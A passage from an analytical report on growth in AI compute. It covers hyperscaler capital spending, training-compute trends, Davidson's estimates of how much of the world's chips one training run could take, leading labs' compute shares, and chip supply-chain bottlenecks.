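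The record so far gives some reason to doubt a forecast of four flat years, but the forecast isn't absurd. The five hyperscalers made up 13% of all capex by companies in the S&P 500 share index in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect them to make up 52% by 2028, according to S&P Global (2026). After that, their share could at most roughly double again, and the companies are already running short of cash.

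### Training compute before ChatGPT

The record for training compute is much longer. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, going back to 1952. Until about 2010 it doubled every 21 months, or grew 1.5-fold a year, close to the pace at which chips were improving. It then began to double every 5.7 months, or grow 4.3-fold a year, as researchers took up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The growth rate clearly changed, but there was no visible jump in the level of compute. The result is nearly the same whether the break is placed in 2010 or in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a famous image-recognition contest.

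Training compute appears to have jumped in late 2015, when large companies began to train a few models, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, on far more computation than anyone else. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to these large-scale models and to the rest. At the start of 2016, the lines are at about 4×10²¹ and 3×10¹⁸ operations, a factor of roughly 1,300 apart. Compute for the ordinary models kept growing at its earlier rate. Compute for the large ones grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months, and by 2022 the gap had shrunk to a factor of about 30.

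At a growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, a 1,300-fold jump equals 4.9 years of progress. So even the largest jump in the history of training compute would fall well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

The distinction between large-scale models and other models is also open to dispute. The researchers first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that selected them, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. The same data also fit a single trend in which training compute doubled every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months afterwards. The analysis depends heavily on two versions of AlphaGo, Master and Zero, which used most of their computation to play simulated games.

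Those two systems show how badly an extrapolation can go wrong near a step. An analysis OpenAI published in 2018 found that training compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, the largest model in May 2020 would have used over 500 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero did in October 2017. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the largest model of 2020, used 1.5 times as much.

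In 2024, Epoch AI statistically compared four curves: a plain exponential, one with a change of slope, one with a step in level, and a hyperbola. For the ten largest models at any time, a plain exponential clearly fits worse than a curve with a break around 2018, after which growth slows to about 4-fold a year. Six years after that break, it was still unclear whether it was a step or a change of slope. The step fits somewhat better if AlphaGo Master and Zero are included, and the change of slope fits very slightly better if they are not.

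Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because early deep-learning experiments had used only a small fraction of the computing power already available. Once researchers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up very fast on existing machines. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain.

The training compute of language models grew much faster than that of other AI systems until about mid-2020, when the largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. Since then, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year.

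### Training compute since ChatGPT

One way to check whether that pace changed when ChatGPT came out is to start from GPT-3, which used 3×10²³ operations, and calculate where steady growth would put later models. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The last row adds Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

| Model | Released | Predicted at 4-fold a year | Predicted at 5-fold a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
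|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁷ | 5×10²⁶ |

All three lie between the two lines. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, too soon for ChatGPT's success to have paid for it, so it belongs to the period before ChatGPT. Record training compute grew 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.0-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. With so few models, the difference means little, but there is no sign of a surge.

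A plain exponential described the data for all notable language models better than a trend with a jump in it. When Epoch AI allowed a jump, the best date for it was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but the growth rate afterward could have been anything from 4-fold to nearly 10,000-fold a year.

There is very little public data on training compute after mid-2025, and there are no comparable estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the details secret. If Grok 4 were still the largest training run in September 2026, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 2.5-fold a year. If growth had continued at 5-fold a year from Grok 4, some model would by then have used more than 3×10²⁷ operations. Both are possible, as is a sudden jump in compute.

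Many of the 2025 estimates are guesses too. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10²⁶) "speculative", and reached it partly by comparing the model with others of its generation. Estimates made this way tend to fall near the trend even when the true values don't, so a chart with many of them will look smoother than the actual growth was.

AI labs also had other uses for their new chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes them using a lot of compute for experiments before committing to a long training run. A company's total compute can therefore jump without a jump in the compute used to train its largest model.

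### Steps and changes of slope

Capex needs the most care to classify, because of the flat year. Vanguard's total grew 28% a year from 2020 to 2022. That was nothing unusual, since Voronoi's figures for four companies imply 32% a year from 2015 to 2020. Extending 28% from 2022 gives the following comparison, in billions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 204 | 261 | 334 | 427 |
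| Vanguard's total | 154 | 241 | 416 | 777 |
| Ratio | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.82 |

Two years after ChatGPT, yearly spending was still below its old trend. Spending grew faster than that trend in both 2025 and 2026, which shows that its growth rate has increased. By 2026 it is 1.8 times the old trend, or 2.4 years ahead of it. From the yearly totals to 2024 alone, that year's 56% rise could reasonably have looked like a recovery from a bad year.

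Chip sales followed the opposite pattern. They rose fourfold in 2023, to 2.5 times the level that a year of growth at the 2025 pace would have produced. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter slowed from sixfold to about 2.5-fold a year, which gives nearly the same ratio, 2.4. So chip sales rose in a step, though it extended into 2024.

| Series | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Level at the break | Type |
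|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, about 2010 | ×1.5 | ×4.3 | no jump | change of slope |
| Training compute of the largest models, 2015–16 | ×4.3 | ×2.3 | up about 1,300-fold | step, then slower growth (disputed) |
| AI chip sales, 2023 | – | ×1.6 by 2025 | up about 2.5-fold | step |
| Hyperscaler capex, 2023 | ×1.3 | ×1.7 | below trend | change of slope |
| Training compute of the largest models, after ChatGPT | ×4.5 | ×4.0 | no jump | neither, up to mid-2025 |

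The last row shows little change after ChatGPT, although money and chips changed sharply. Spending on the largest runs had already been growing quickly for years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Davidson expected growth of about 2.6-fold a year after the wake-up, so spending on the largest runs was already growing at close to that pace six years before ChatGPT.

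Developers could keep this up through a year of flat capex because the sums were so small. A $100 million training run in 2023 would have been less than a thousandth of what the hyperscalers spent that year, and any of them could have found the extra $200 million to triple it without increasing its overall budget.

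## What share of the world's AI compute could one training run take?

The supply of chips left developers as much room for larger training runs as the supply of money did. The largest known training run of mid-2025 used well under 1% of the computation that the world's AI chips could perform in a year. A developer that wants a run ten times that size can wait years for the industry to make more chips, or it can use a larger fraction of the existing ones, which requires contracts and engineers but no new factory. The largest run can therefore grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips, at least for a while.

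It has done so before. Between 2012 and 2018, by OpenAI's count, the largest run grew 300,000-fold. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson allowed 30% a year for chips that gave more computation per dollar, and another 30% for the world's growing spending on them. Over six years those two account for a factor of about 37. The remaining factor, roughly 8,000, came from runs taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. (The count ends with AlphaGo Zero, which was far above trend, so 8,000 is probably too high.)

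Three things determine the share:

share of a year's computation = developer's share of the world's chips × fraction of those chips that the run gets × length of the run in years

A developer that devoted 30% of the world's chips to one run for four months would use 10% of the world's computation for that year. A developer can raise the share by renting more chips, moving chips from other work, or extending the run.

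### Davidson's estimate of the headroom

Davidson needed to know how far this could go. He hired Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, who spent about ten hours estimating how much computation all the world's chips could perform in a year. The answer depended on which chips he counted:

- 2×10²⁸ operations for separate graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip behind most AI;
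- 4×10²⁸ with the graphics processors built into laptops and other devices;
- 2×10²⁹ with the slower general-purpose processors in phones and the like.

These totals assume that every chip runs at full speed all year, and that the world has twice as many chips as it makes in a year. Davidson thought the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

He took 10% as a realistic ceiling for one run, again using the example of 30% of the world's computing power for four months. He thought even that was somewhat aggressive, though he expected developers to have strong economic reasons to combine chips. This put the ceiling between 2×10²⁷ and 2×10²⁸ operations. The largest public run as of July 2022, Google's PaLM, had used about 2×10²⁴. The headroom, the factor by which the largest run could grow just by taking a larger share of existing chips, was therefore between 1,000 and 10,000.

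Davidson expected much of the room for the largest training run's share to grow to be used up before any wake-up. He guessed that by 2030, spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's supply of suitable chips grew about fivefold. The run's share would therefore grow about 80-fold, leaving room for it to grow by another one to two orders of magnitude.

How fast developers could use up the headroom was, in his words, a wild guess, and he gave two versions of it. His summary has the share growing at 75% a year after the wake-up, and his main text has 110%. Both are instantaneous rates, which compound continuously, so a rate of 75% multiplies the share by e^0.75, or 2.1, over a full year. Here are both, with the other rates he mentioned:

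| | Instantaneous rate | Growth in a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case he found conceivable | 55% | ×1.7 | 4.2 years |
| Summary | 75% | ×2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Main text | 110% | ×3.0 | 2.1 years |
| His estimate for 2012–2018 | 150% | ×4.5 | 1.5 years |
| Fast case he found conceivable | 450% | ×90 | 6 months |

His central guess of 2.6-fold yearly growth in spending on the largest run, quoted earlier, uses the 75% rate. The 110% rate would give 3.7-fold growth. He chose rates below the historical one because he expected the engineering to get harder. Engineers have to divide one training run among more and more chips without leaving any idle, and factories that make other processors would have to switch to AI chips.

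Davidson worried about a single large purchase. In this scenario, one buyer makes a deal with Nvidia, or with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, for most of a year's output, and uses it to train a model on 100 times more computation than any before. The effect depends on how much more effective compute is needed to get from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform nearly all of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times more, but he said that neither a factor of ten nor a factor of 100 million would surprise him. If the factor is 100 or less, that one purchase would provide enough compute to get from the first kind of AI to the second.

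### The estimate with newer numbers

Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were working at that point.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 16 million chips would perform about 2×10²⁹ operations in a year (31.5 million seconds). Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used 5×10²⁶, or 0.25% of that. Davidson's 10% ceiling would be 2×10²⁸, which is 40 times Grok 4's compute, or 1.6 orders of magnitude more. At his two rates of growth, the share would take 4.9 or 3.4 years to reach the ceiling.

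If chips ran at full speed, as Davidson assumed, the world total would be 5×10²⁹ and the headroom a factor of 100. Either way, headroom had fallen by the end of 2025 into the range he expected for 2030. The comparison is loose because his lowest total includes graphics processors in gaming computers, while the new total counts only AI chips.

A bigger problem is that the 16 million is a count for December, while xAI trained Grok 4 on chips that were already working before the model's release in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the compute stock tripled during 2025. If the world began the year with a third of 20 million H100-equivalents, Grok 4 took about 0.6% of a year's computation at that level, and the headroom was a factor of 17.

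Nobody outside the companies knows how large the largest training run was by the end of September 2026, so the headroom at that date is uncertain. If the stock of AI chips kept tripling every year, about 36 million H100-equivalents were working by then. In that case, the headroom had grown to a factor of about 90 if Grok 4 was still the largest run. It was about 14 if the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, to a little over 3×10²⁷ operations.

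The calculation also assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is its speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI instead converts other chips into H100-equivalents using their top speed with 8-bit numbers. Training in 8-bit arithmetic gets more operations out of the same chips, which would raise the ceiling somewhat. This is a minor correction compared with the missing data on 2026 models.

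The single purchase Davidson described is still physically possible, but it would now cost much more. When he wrote, he estimated the whole market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year, so any of the big technology companies could have paid for half of it. In 2025, on the estimates given earlier, the world spent $196 billion on AI chips. Half of that year's chips, about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, could perform 2.8×10²⁸ operations in four months, 56 times as many as Grok 4's training used. They would have cost about $98 billion, not counting the buildings to house them or the price increase such a large order would cause. For comparison, Amazon's total planned capex for 2026 is about $220 billion.

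### How much the leading laboratories use

No developer has 30% of the world's chips, so none could reach the 10% ceiling with a four-month run. The shortfall depends on each developer's share of the compute stock, which is hard to estimate because the companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips but use many of them for other things, such as choosing which videos and ads people see.

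OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses. Epoch AI converted the power into chips from the specifications of Nvidia's main AI chips and servers, with assumptions about which generations OpenAI was using each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results, and dividing one column by the other gives the power per chip:

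| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 | 1,900 watts |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 | 1,600 watts |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743,000 | 1,100 watts |

OpenAI's electrical power grew about tenfold in two years, while its computing power grew 17-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt. The conversion from electrical power to computing power assumes that OpenAI counted only the power drawn by computing equipment. If the company included cooling and other overheads, it had up to 30% fewer chips than estimated.

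OpenAI's spending provides a rough check on the totals for the start and end of 2025. News reports put its spending on cloud computing at $16 billion that year. At $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for about 910,000 H100s running all year, which is well between the two totals.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and thought that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half. In September it published estimates for each of the five. The table compares these with the world's total working compute, which was 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six.

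| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 8% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

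So "less than half" is clearly true with the short delay but narrowly false with the long one. The totals also leave out chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including them might raise each laboratory's figure by about a quarter.

Epoch AI does not break down who uses the rest, but suggests it goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Many of those chips are committed under long contracts, but a laboratory can buy other users out. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. The deal did not require any new chips to be made, and Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the computing power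 Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

### When the laboratories' share can rise no further

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth for both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The world's compute stock is growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI worked out what happens if two companies start with 20% of the stock and keep growing fourfold while the world grows threefold. Their share rises by a third every year:

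| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies' share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

If training runs kept growing fourfold a year while the world's supply of AI chips grew threefold, a single run would need 112% of the world's chips in year 6. Growth in training runs would therefore have to slow to threefold a year before then, even if developers had unlimited money and chip production kept growing as fast as ever.

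The date depends heavily on the starting share and on the gap between the two growth rates. All five developers together, starting from 38%, would reach the limit in a little over three years. The world's compute may also grow more slowly than threefold a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is rising about 70% a year, and Epoch AI notes that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of only 2.2-fold a year. At that pace the two companies would reach the limit in 2.7 years.

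After that, training runs could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's compute did too. Epoch AI calculates that world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

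The alternative is that growth slows but continues. Suppose the stock of chips has been tripling every year, so that two thirds of them are less than a year old, and production then stays flat. The stock still grows by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. These figures exclude improvements in chips and losses as old ones wear out. The next section covers how fast production can grow.

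This limit applies to everything the laboratories do with their chips. The largest training run is a small part of that, so it could keep growing for some time after the laboratory's share of the world's chips stops rising.

### Dividing compute inside a laboratory

A laboratory uses its chips mainly to run finished models for customers (inference), to do research, and to carry out the final training runs that produce the models it sells. Research includes trial runs, training models that it never releases, and generating text for other models to learn from.

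Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. About $1.8 billion went on inference and $5 billion on research and training together. The largest final run was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s working for 90 to 165 days. The final runs of all the models OpenAI released over the matching period cost about $500 million, which is a tenth of the research and training budget and 7% of the total. (The overall spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with the last months of the year still a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread some of its research costs.)

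Like OpenAI, two smaller Chinese developers spent only a minority of their research and training money on final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, using costs the companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, without which it falls to about 12%. Final runs probably took a larger share of computing operations than of money, because engineers keep the chips busier during a final run than during experiments.

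In principle, a laboratory could make its largest training run many times bigger without renting more chips. At the end of 2025, all of OpenAI's chips together could have performed about 7×10²⁷ operations in four months, 15 times as many as were used to train Grok 4. OpenAI divided its computing power that year roughly evenly between customers and research. If it had kept serving its customers and stopped all other research, it could have done a run about 7 times as large as Grok 4's.

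Neither would have been easy. In 2024, at least, OpenAI's chips were in data centres belonging to several companies, and probably only about 100,000 of them were connected well enough to work on one run. Stopping the experiments would also have left OpenAI with little evidence about how to carry out such an enormous run.

The share of a company's compute that goes to one training run can also fall quickly, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI very probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

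The relative value of two kinds of training had changed. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to use what it knows, for instance by practising on problems with answers that a computer can check. Developers used to put about 100 times as much computation into pre-training as into post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that taught models to reason through problems at length. These methods worked so well that a developer could cut pre-training by a factor of about ten and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

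OpenAI could presumably have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead. Epoch AI thinks that, with competitors close behind, the company had too little time and too few chips for the necessary experiments, or else too little training data. Laboratories were then increasing post-training compute roughly tenfold every four months, a pace at which it would soon no longer be a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again within about a year, possibly very fast, since laboratories had kept adding chips while their runs stayed small. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but has not said how much compute it used.

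Some of these divisions can change much faster than others. A laboratory can move chips from experiments to a final run as soon as it has a run worth starting, provided the chips are in the right place. Taking chips away from customers is technically as quick, but it costs revenue straight away. Google and Meta can also draw on the chips that run their older businesses. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its chips about equally between recommendations and advanced AI in mid-2025, and the company shifted heavily towards advanced AI later that year.

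New uses can also grow quickly and compete with training for chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI's own researchers were doubling their use of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, roughly every month. The finding measures usage at the prices customers pay, so it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's chips the agents use. At that rate, though, even a tiny share would become large within a year.

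### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) tries to combine all these shares. It supplied the computing numbers for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year, and that the leading company's share would rise from 5% to 15–20%. Together, these would give that company 40 times as much computing power in three years.

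The first part has held up well so far. Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which falls between Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million working and 20 million sold. He projected that the leading company would have about 9% of the stock around then, a little less than Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI.

For the training runs, he multiplied the company's share of the world's compute by the fraction it would devote to training. The last column shows the product.

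| Training period | Operations | Company's share of world compute | Fraction used for training | Training as a share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 1×10²⁷ | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 4×10²⁷ | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 2×10²⁸ | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Mar – Aug 2027 | 1×10²⁸ more | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Aug – Dec 2027 | 1×10²⁸ more | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

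The third run takes 5% of the world's AI compute for a year, half of Davidson's ceiling. After that the share falls, although the company keeps growing. Dean assumed that once AI systems do much of the research, the scarce resource is compute to test their ideas, so experiments rise from 4% of the company's compute in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. If he is right, a laboratory with very capable AI would have strong reasons not to make a single training run as large as it could.

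This part of the forecast is much less certain, as Dean acknowledged by calling it exploratory. The first run he forecast, due by May 2025, is twice the size of Grok 4. He also estimated that training runs took 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, while Epoch AI attributes only 7% of OpenAI's spending to final runs. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, because Dean's category could include large runs that never led to a product. Even so, a run can't take 40% of a lab's compute if the lab needs most of that compute to work out what to run.

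Dean's totals can also be used to estimate roughly how fast the share has been rising. They imply a world stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 and 8.5 million two years later. Assuming the same 40% utilisation, GPT-4 used about 0.08% of a year's world computation and Grok 4 about 0.5%. The share therefore rose sixfold in the 28 months between their releases, or 2.1-fold a year. This equals the lower of Davidson's two guesses for the period after a wake-up, though the close match is partly luck, since the estimate rests on two models and an uncertain stock. The rising share explains how the largest runs could keep growing more than fourfold a year while the stock only roughly doubled each year.

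### Would using up the headroom early prevent a later jump?

Davidson concluded that one sure way to prevent a sudden 100-fold jump in the size of the largest run, just as AI is becoming very capable, is to make runs that big beforehand, so that there is no room left for a jump. He did not recommend this, because larger runs now might themselves trigger the wake-up, bringing advanced AI forward by many years and leaving less time for safety work.

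A training run already at the ceiling can grow only as fast as the supply and quality of chips allow, but headroom returns whenever the compute stock grows faster than the largest run. If the stock triples every year, developers who keep their runs the same size for a year end it with three times as much headroom. Something like this happened at OpenAI between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because researchers had found a way to get the same performance with less compute, which nobody would have planned for. To keep headroom from returning, developers would have to go on making runs larger even when smaller ones were the better investment.

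It also matters who has used up what. When Epoch AI writes about laboratories running out of headroom, it means that they have most of the world's chips. Davidson means that a single run does. The first can happen without the second, and then a sudden jump becomes easier to arrange. Suppose two companies end up with 40% of the world's chips each, and the larger run of the two takes 5% of its owner's chips for four months. It uses 0.7% of a year's world computation. If the owner then gives the next run 75% of its chips for four months, that run uses 10%, and the largest run has grown 15-fold without a purchase, a new contract or anything an outsider would notice in the sales of chips. OpenAI, with 11% of the world's chips at the end of 2025, could have reached only about 4% in four months, even by putting every chip on one run. (Governments could get there sooner by ordering several companies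 to pool their chips.)

Such a company would have to give up most of its customer income and most of its experiments for those four months. It might accept that if it expected the run to produce something far more valuable than its existing products, but it would not do so just for a better chatbot. The possible increase in the size of a training run therefore grows as computing power concentrates in fewer companies, but their willingness to attempt it depends on how much they expect from one more run.

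Davidson based his 10% ceiling on his judgment about what is practical, so it isn't a fixed limit. A developer with 30% of the world's chips could exceed it just by training for six months instead of four.

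## How fast can money become working chips?

A developer that has all the chips it can rent must wait for the industry to make more. Spending more shortens the wait only up to a point, because a new AI chip passes through several factories, some of which take years to expand.

### From an order to a working chip

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most other AI chip designers. It prints their circuits on silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that pass data to a processor very quickly. TSMC then joins processors and memory in a single package using a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). An Nvidia Blackwell package holds two large processors and eight stacks of memory. After testing, the packages go into servers, which go into a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run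 them.

When the factories have room, a buyer of tens of thousands of chips waits about half a year, as Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 essay on lead times. When they don't, someone has to expand a link in the chain:

| Link | How to expand it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | new machines in an existing fab | about 2 years |
| Processors | a new cutting-edge fab | 4–5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | new machines in an existing fab | perhaps 2 years |
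| Advanced packaging | new machines | up to 8 months for delivery alone |
| Buildings | a new data centre | 1–2 years, or up to 3.6 for some large ones |
| Power | a large new power station | 2–3 years |
| Installation | putting chips into a finished building | a few weeks to 3 months |

The figures for fabs, power stations and ordinary data centres come from Epoch AI's essay. The memory figure is a guess, based on the assumption that memory fabs expand about as fast as TSMC's. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, packaging machines used to arrive within three to six months but can now take eight. The upper figure for data centres is from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes sites that Epoch AI tracks by satellite. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three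 months to install them in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. New buildings take longer. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and the first working chips, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

Companies can expand every stage of the chip supply chain at once, so the total wait is as long as the slowest expansion, not the sum of them all. But the stage with the least capacity limits total output. If the world can package 10 million chips a year but has memory for only 8 million, it gets 8 million, and spending another billion dollars on packaging doesn't increase that number.

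In 2024, when Epoch AI studied how far AI training could grow by 2030, packaging and memory were limiting chip production. Epoch AI expected power to become the first serious limit on the largest training runs, because a big increase in power supply takes three to five years from the decision to build.

Two years later the main shortage was still in chips. In July TSMC's packaging capacity was still "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026), which reports on the earnings conference where TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the state of packaging. By September TSMC was also short of capacity on its two most advanced manufacturing processes, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

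The same steps were probably the main bottlenecks in 2025, though the evidence is less direct. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and its rivals were still short of chips in July 2026, which suggests the shortage began earlier. Installation was a smaller problem, since most of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were already working.

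The shortage has also spread. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that makers of chips on older processes have raised their prices. Testing may be the next problem, because a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and Rubin, the next generation, could take seven times as long.

### Why the stock is smoother than the spending

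Orders for chips can double in a week. The compute stock can't, because it consists of everything that companies have installed over several years.

At the end of 2025, 16 million H100-equivalents were working. If that stock triples in a year, as it did in 2025, companies add 32 million and the stock reaches 48 million. If additions instead jump to twice their trend and stay there, companies add 64 million in the first year and the stock reaches 80 million, or 1.67 times its trend level. That puts the stock ln(80/48) ÷ ln 3 = 0.465 years ahead of trend, or about five and a half months.

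Chips don't arrive the day a company orders them, however. With a half-year wait for delivery, additions stay on trend for six months and double only after that:

| Working H100-equivalents (millions) | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 16 | 28 | 48 | 144 |
| Additions double at once | 16 | 39 | 80 | 272 |
| Additions double after 6 months | 16 | 28 | 68 | 260 |

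With the delay, orders stay at twice their old level for six months before the number of working chips rises above trend. By the end of the first year, the number is 42% above trend, or 0.32 years ahead.

So a step up in additions makes the stock grow faster only temporarily. Without the delay, the stock grows fivefold in the first year and 3.4-fold in the second, then its growth settles back towards threefold a year. The stock approaches twice its trend level, which would put it 0.63 years ahead of trend, but never passes it.

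The total stock of AI chips smooths out changes in purchases less than the stocks in older industries do, because it triples every year and so consists mostly of recent purchases. In a stock that grew only 20% a year, doubling the additions would put the total just 17% above trend after one year, though that would equal ten months of growth at the 20% rate.

The example also assumes that factories can double chip output six months after the order. Given the lead times above, they could do that only with a lot of idle capacity.

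### Davidson's guess about supply

Davidson had to guess how fast the factories could expand if the whole world wanted chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he settled on a continuous rate of 22% after the wake-up, or 1.25-fold a year. He had four rough comparisons:

| Comparison | Growth rate | Range he drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole semiconductor industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% |
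| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Number of fabs, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He thought the first comparison was the least informative because weak demand had held the industry back, so he averaged the midpoints of the other three. He would have been surprised by a growth rate below 10% or above 40%. At 40%, production doubles in 21 months, which seemed very quick to him for such a complicated process.

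Each comparison has an obvious flaw, and he adjusted for some of these flaws. American wartime munitions output grew at rates of up to 80%, but it started low, and much of the growth came from converting existing factories. Nobody can convert an ordinary factory to make cutting-edge chips. TSMC could hire experts from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do, and its workforce was growing at only 8%. The fab comparison assumes that the staff of every existing fab can help set up a new one while training people to run it.

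Since then TSMC has grown faster than his central guess. It expects its 2026 sales to rise 44% in dollars, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That equals a continuous growth rate of 36%, just inside the range that wouldn't have surprised him. Fourth-quarter sales are forecast to be 58% higher than a year earlier, a continuous rate of 46%, which is outside that range. Some of this growth comes from higher prices and more expensive products, so the number of chips has probably grown less.

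World spending on AI chips has grown much faster still. The increases given earlier, 3.1-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025, equal continuous rates of 112% and 49%. Both are above Davidson's 40%, but they don't contradict his estimate, which was of how fast the industry could add capacity. AI chip production can also grow by taking over existing capacity.

### Taking capacity from other products

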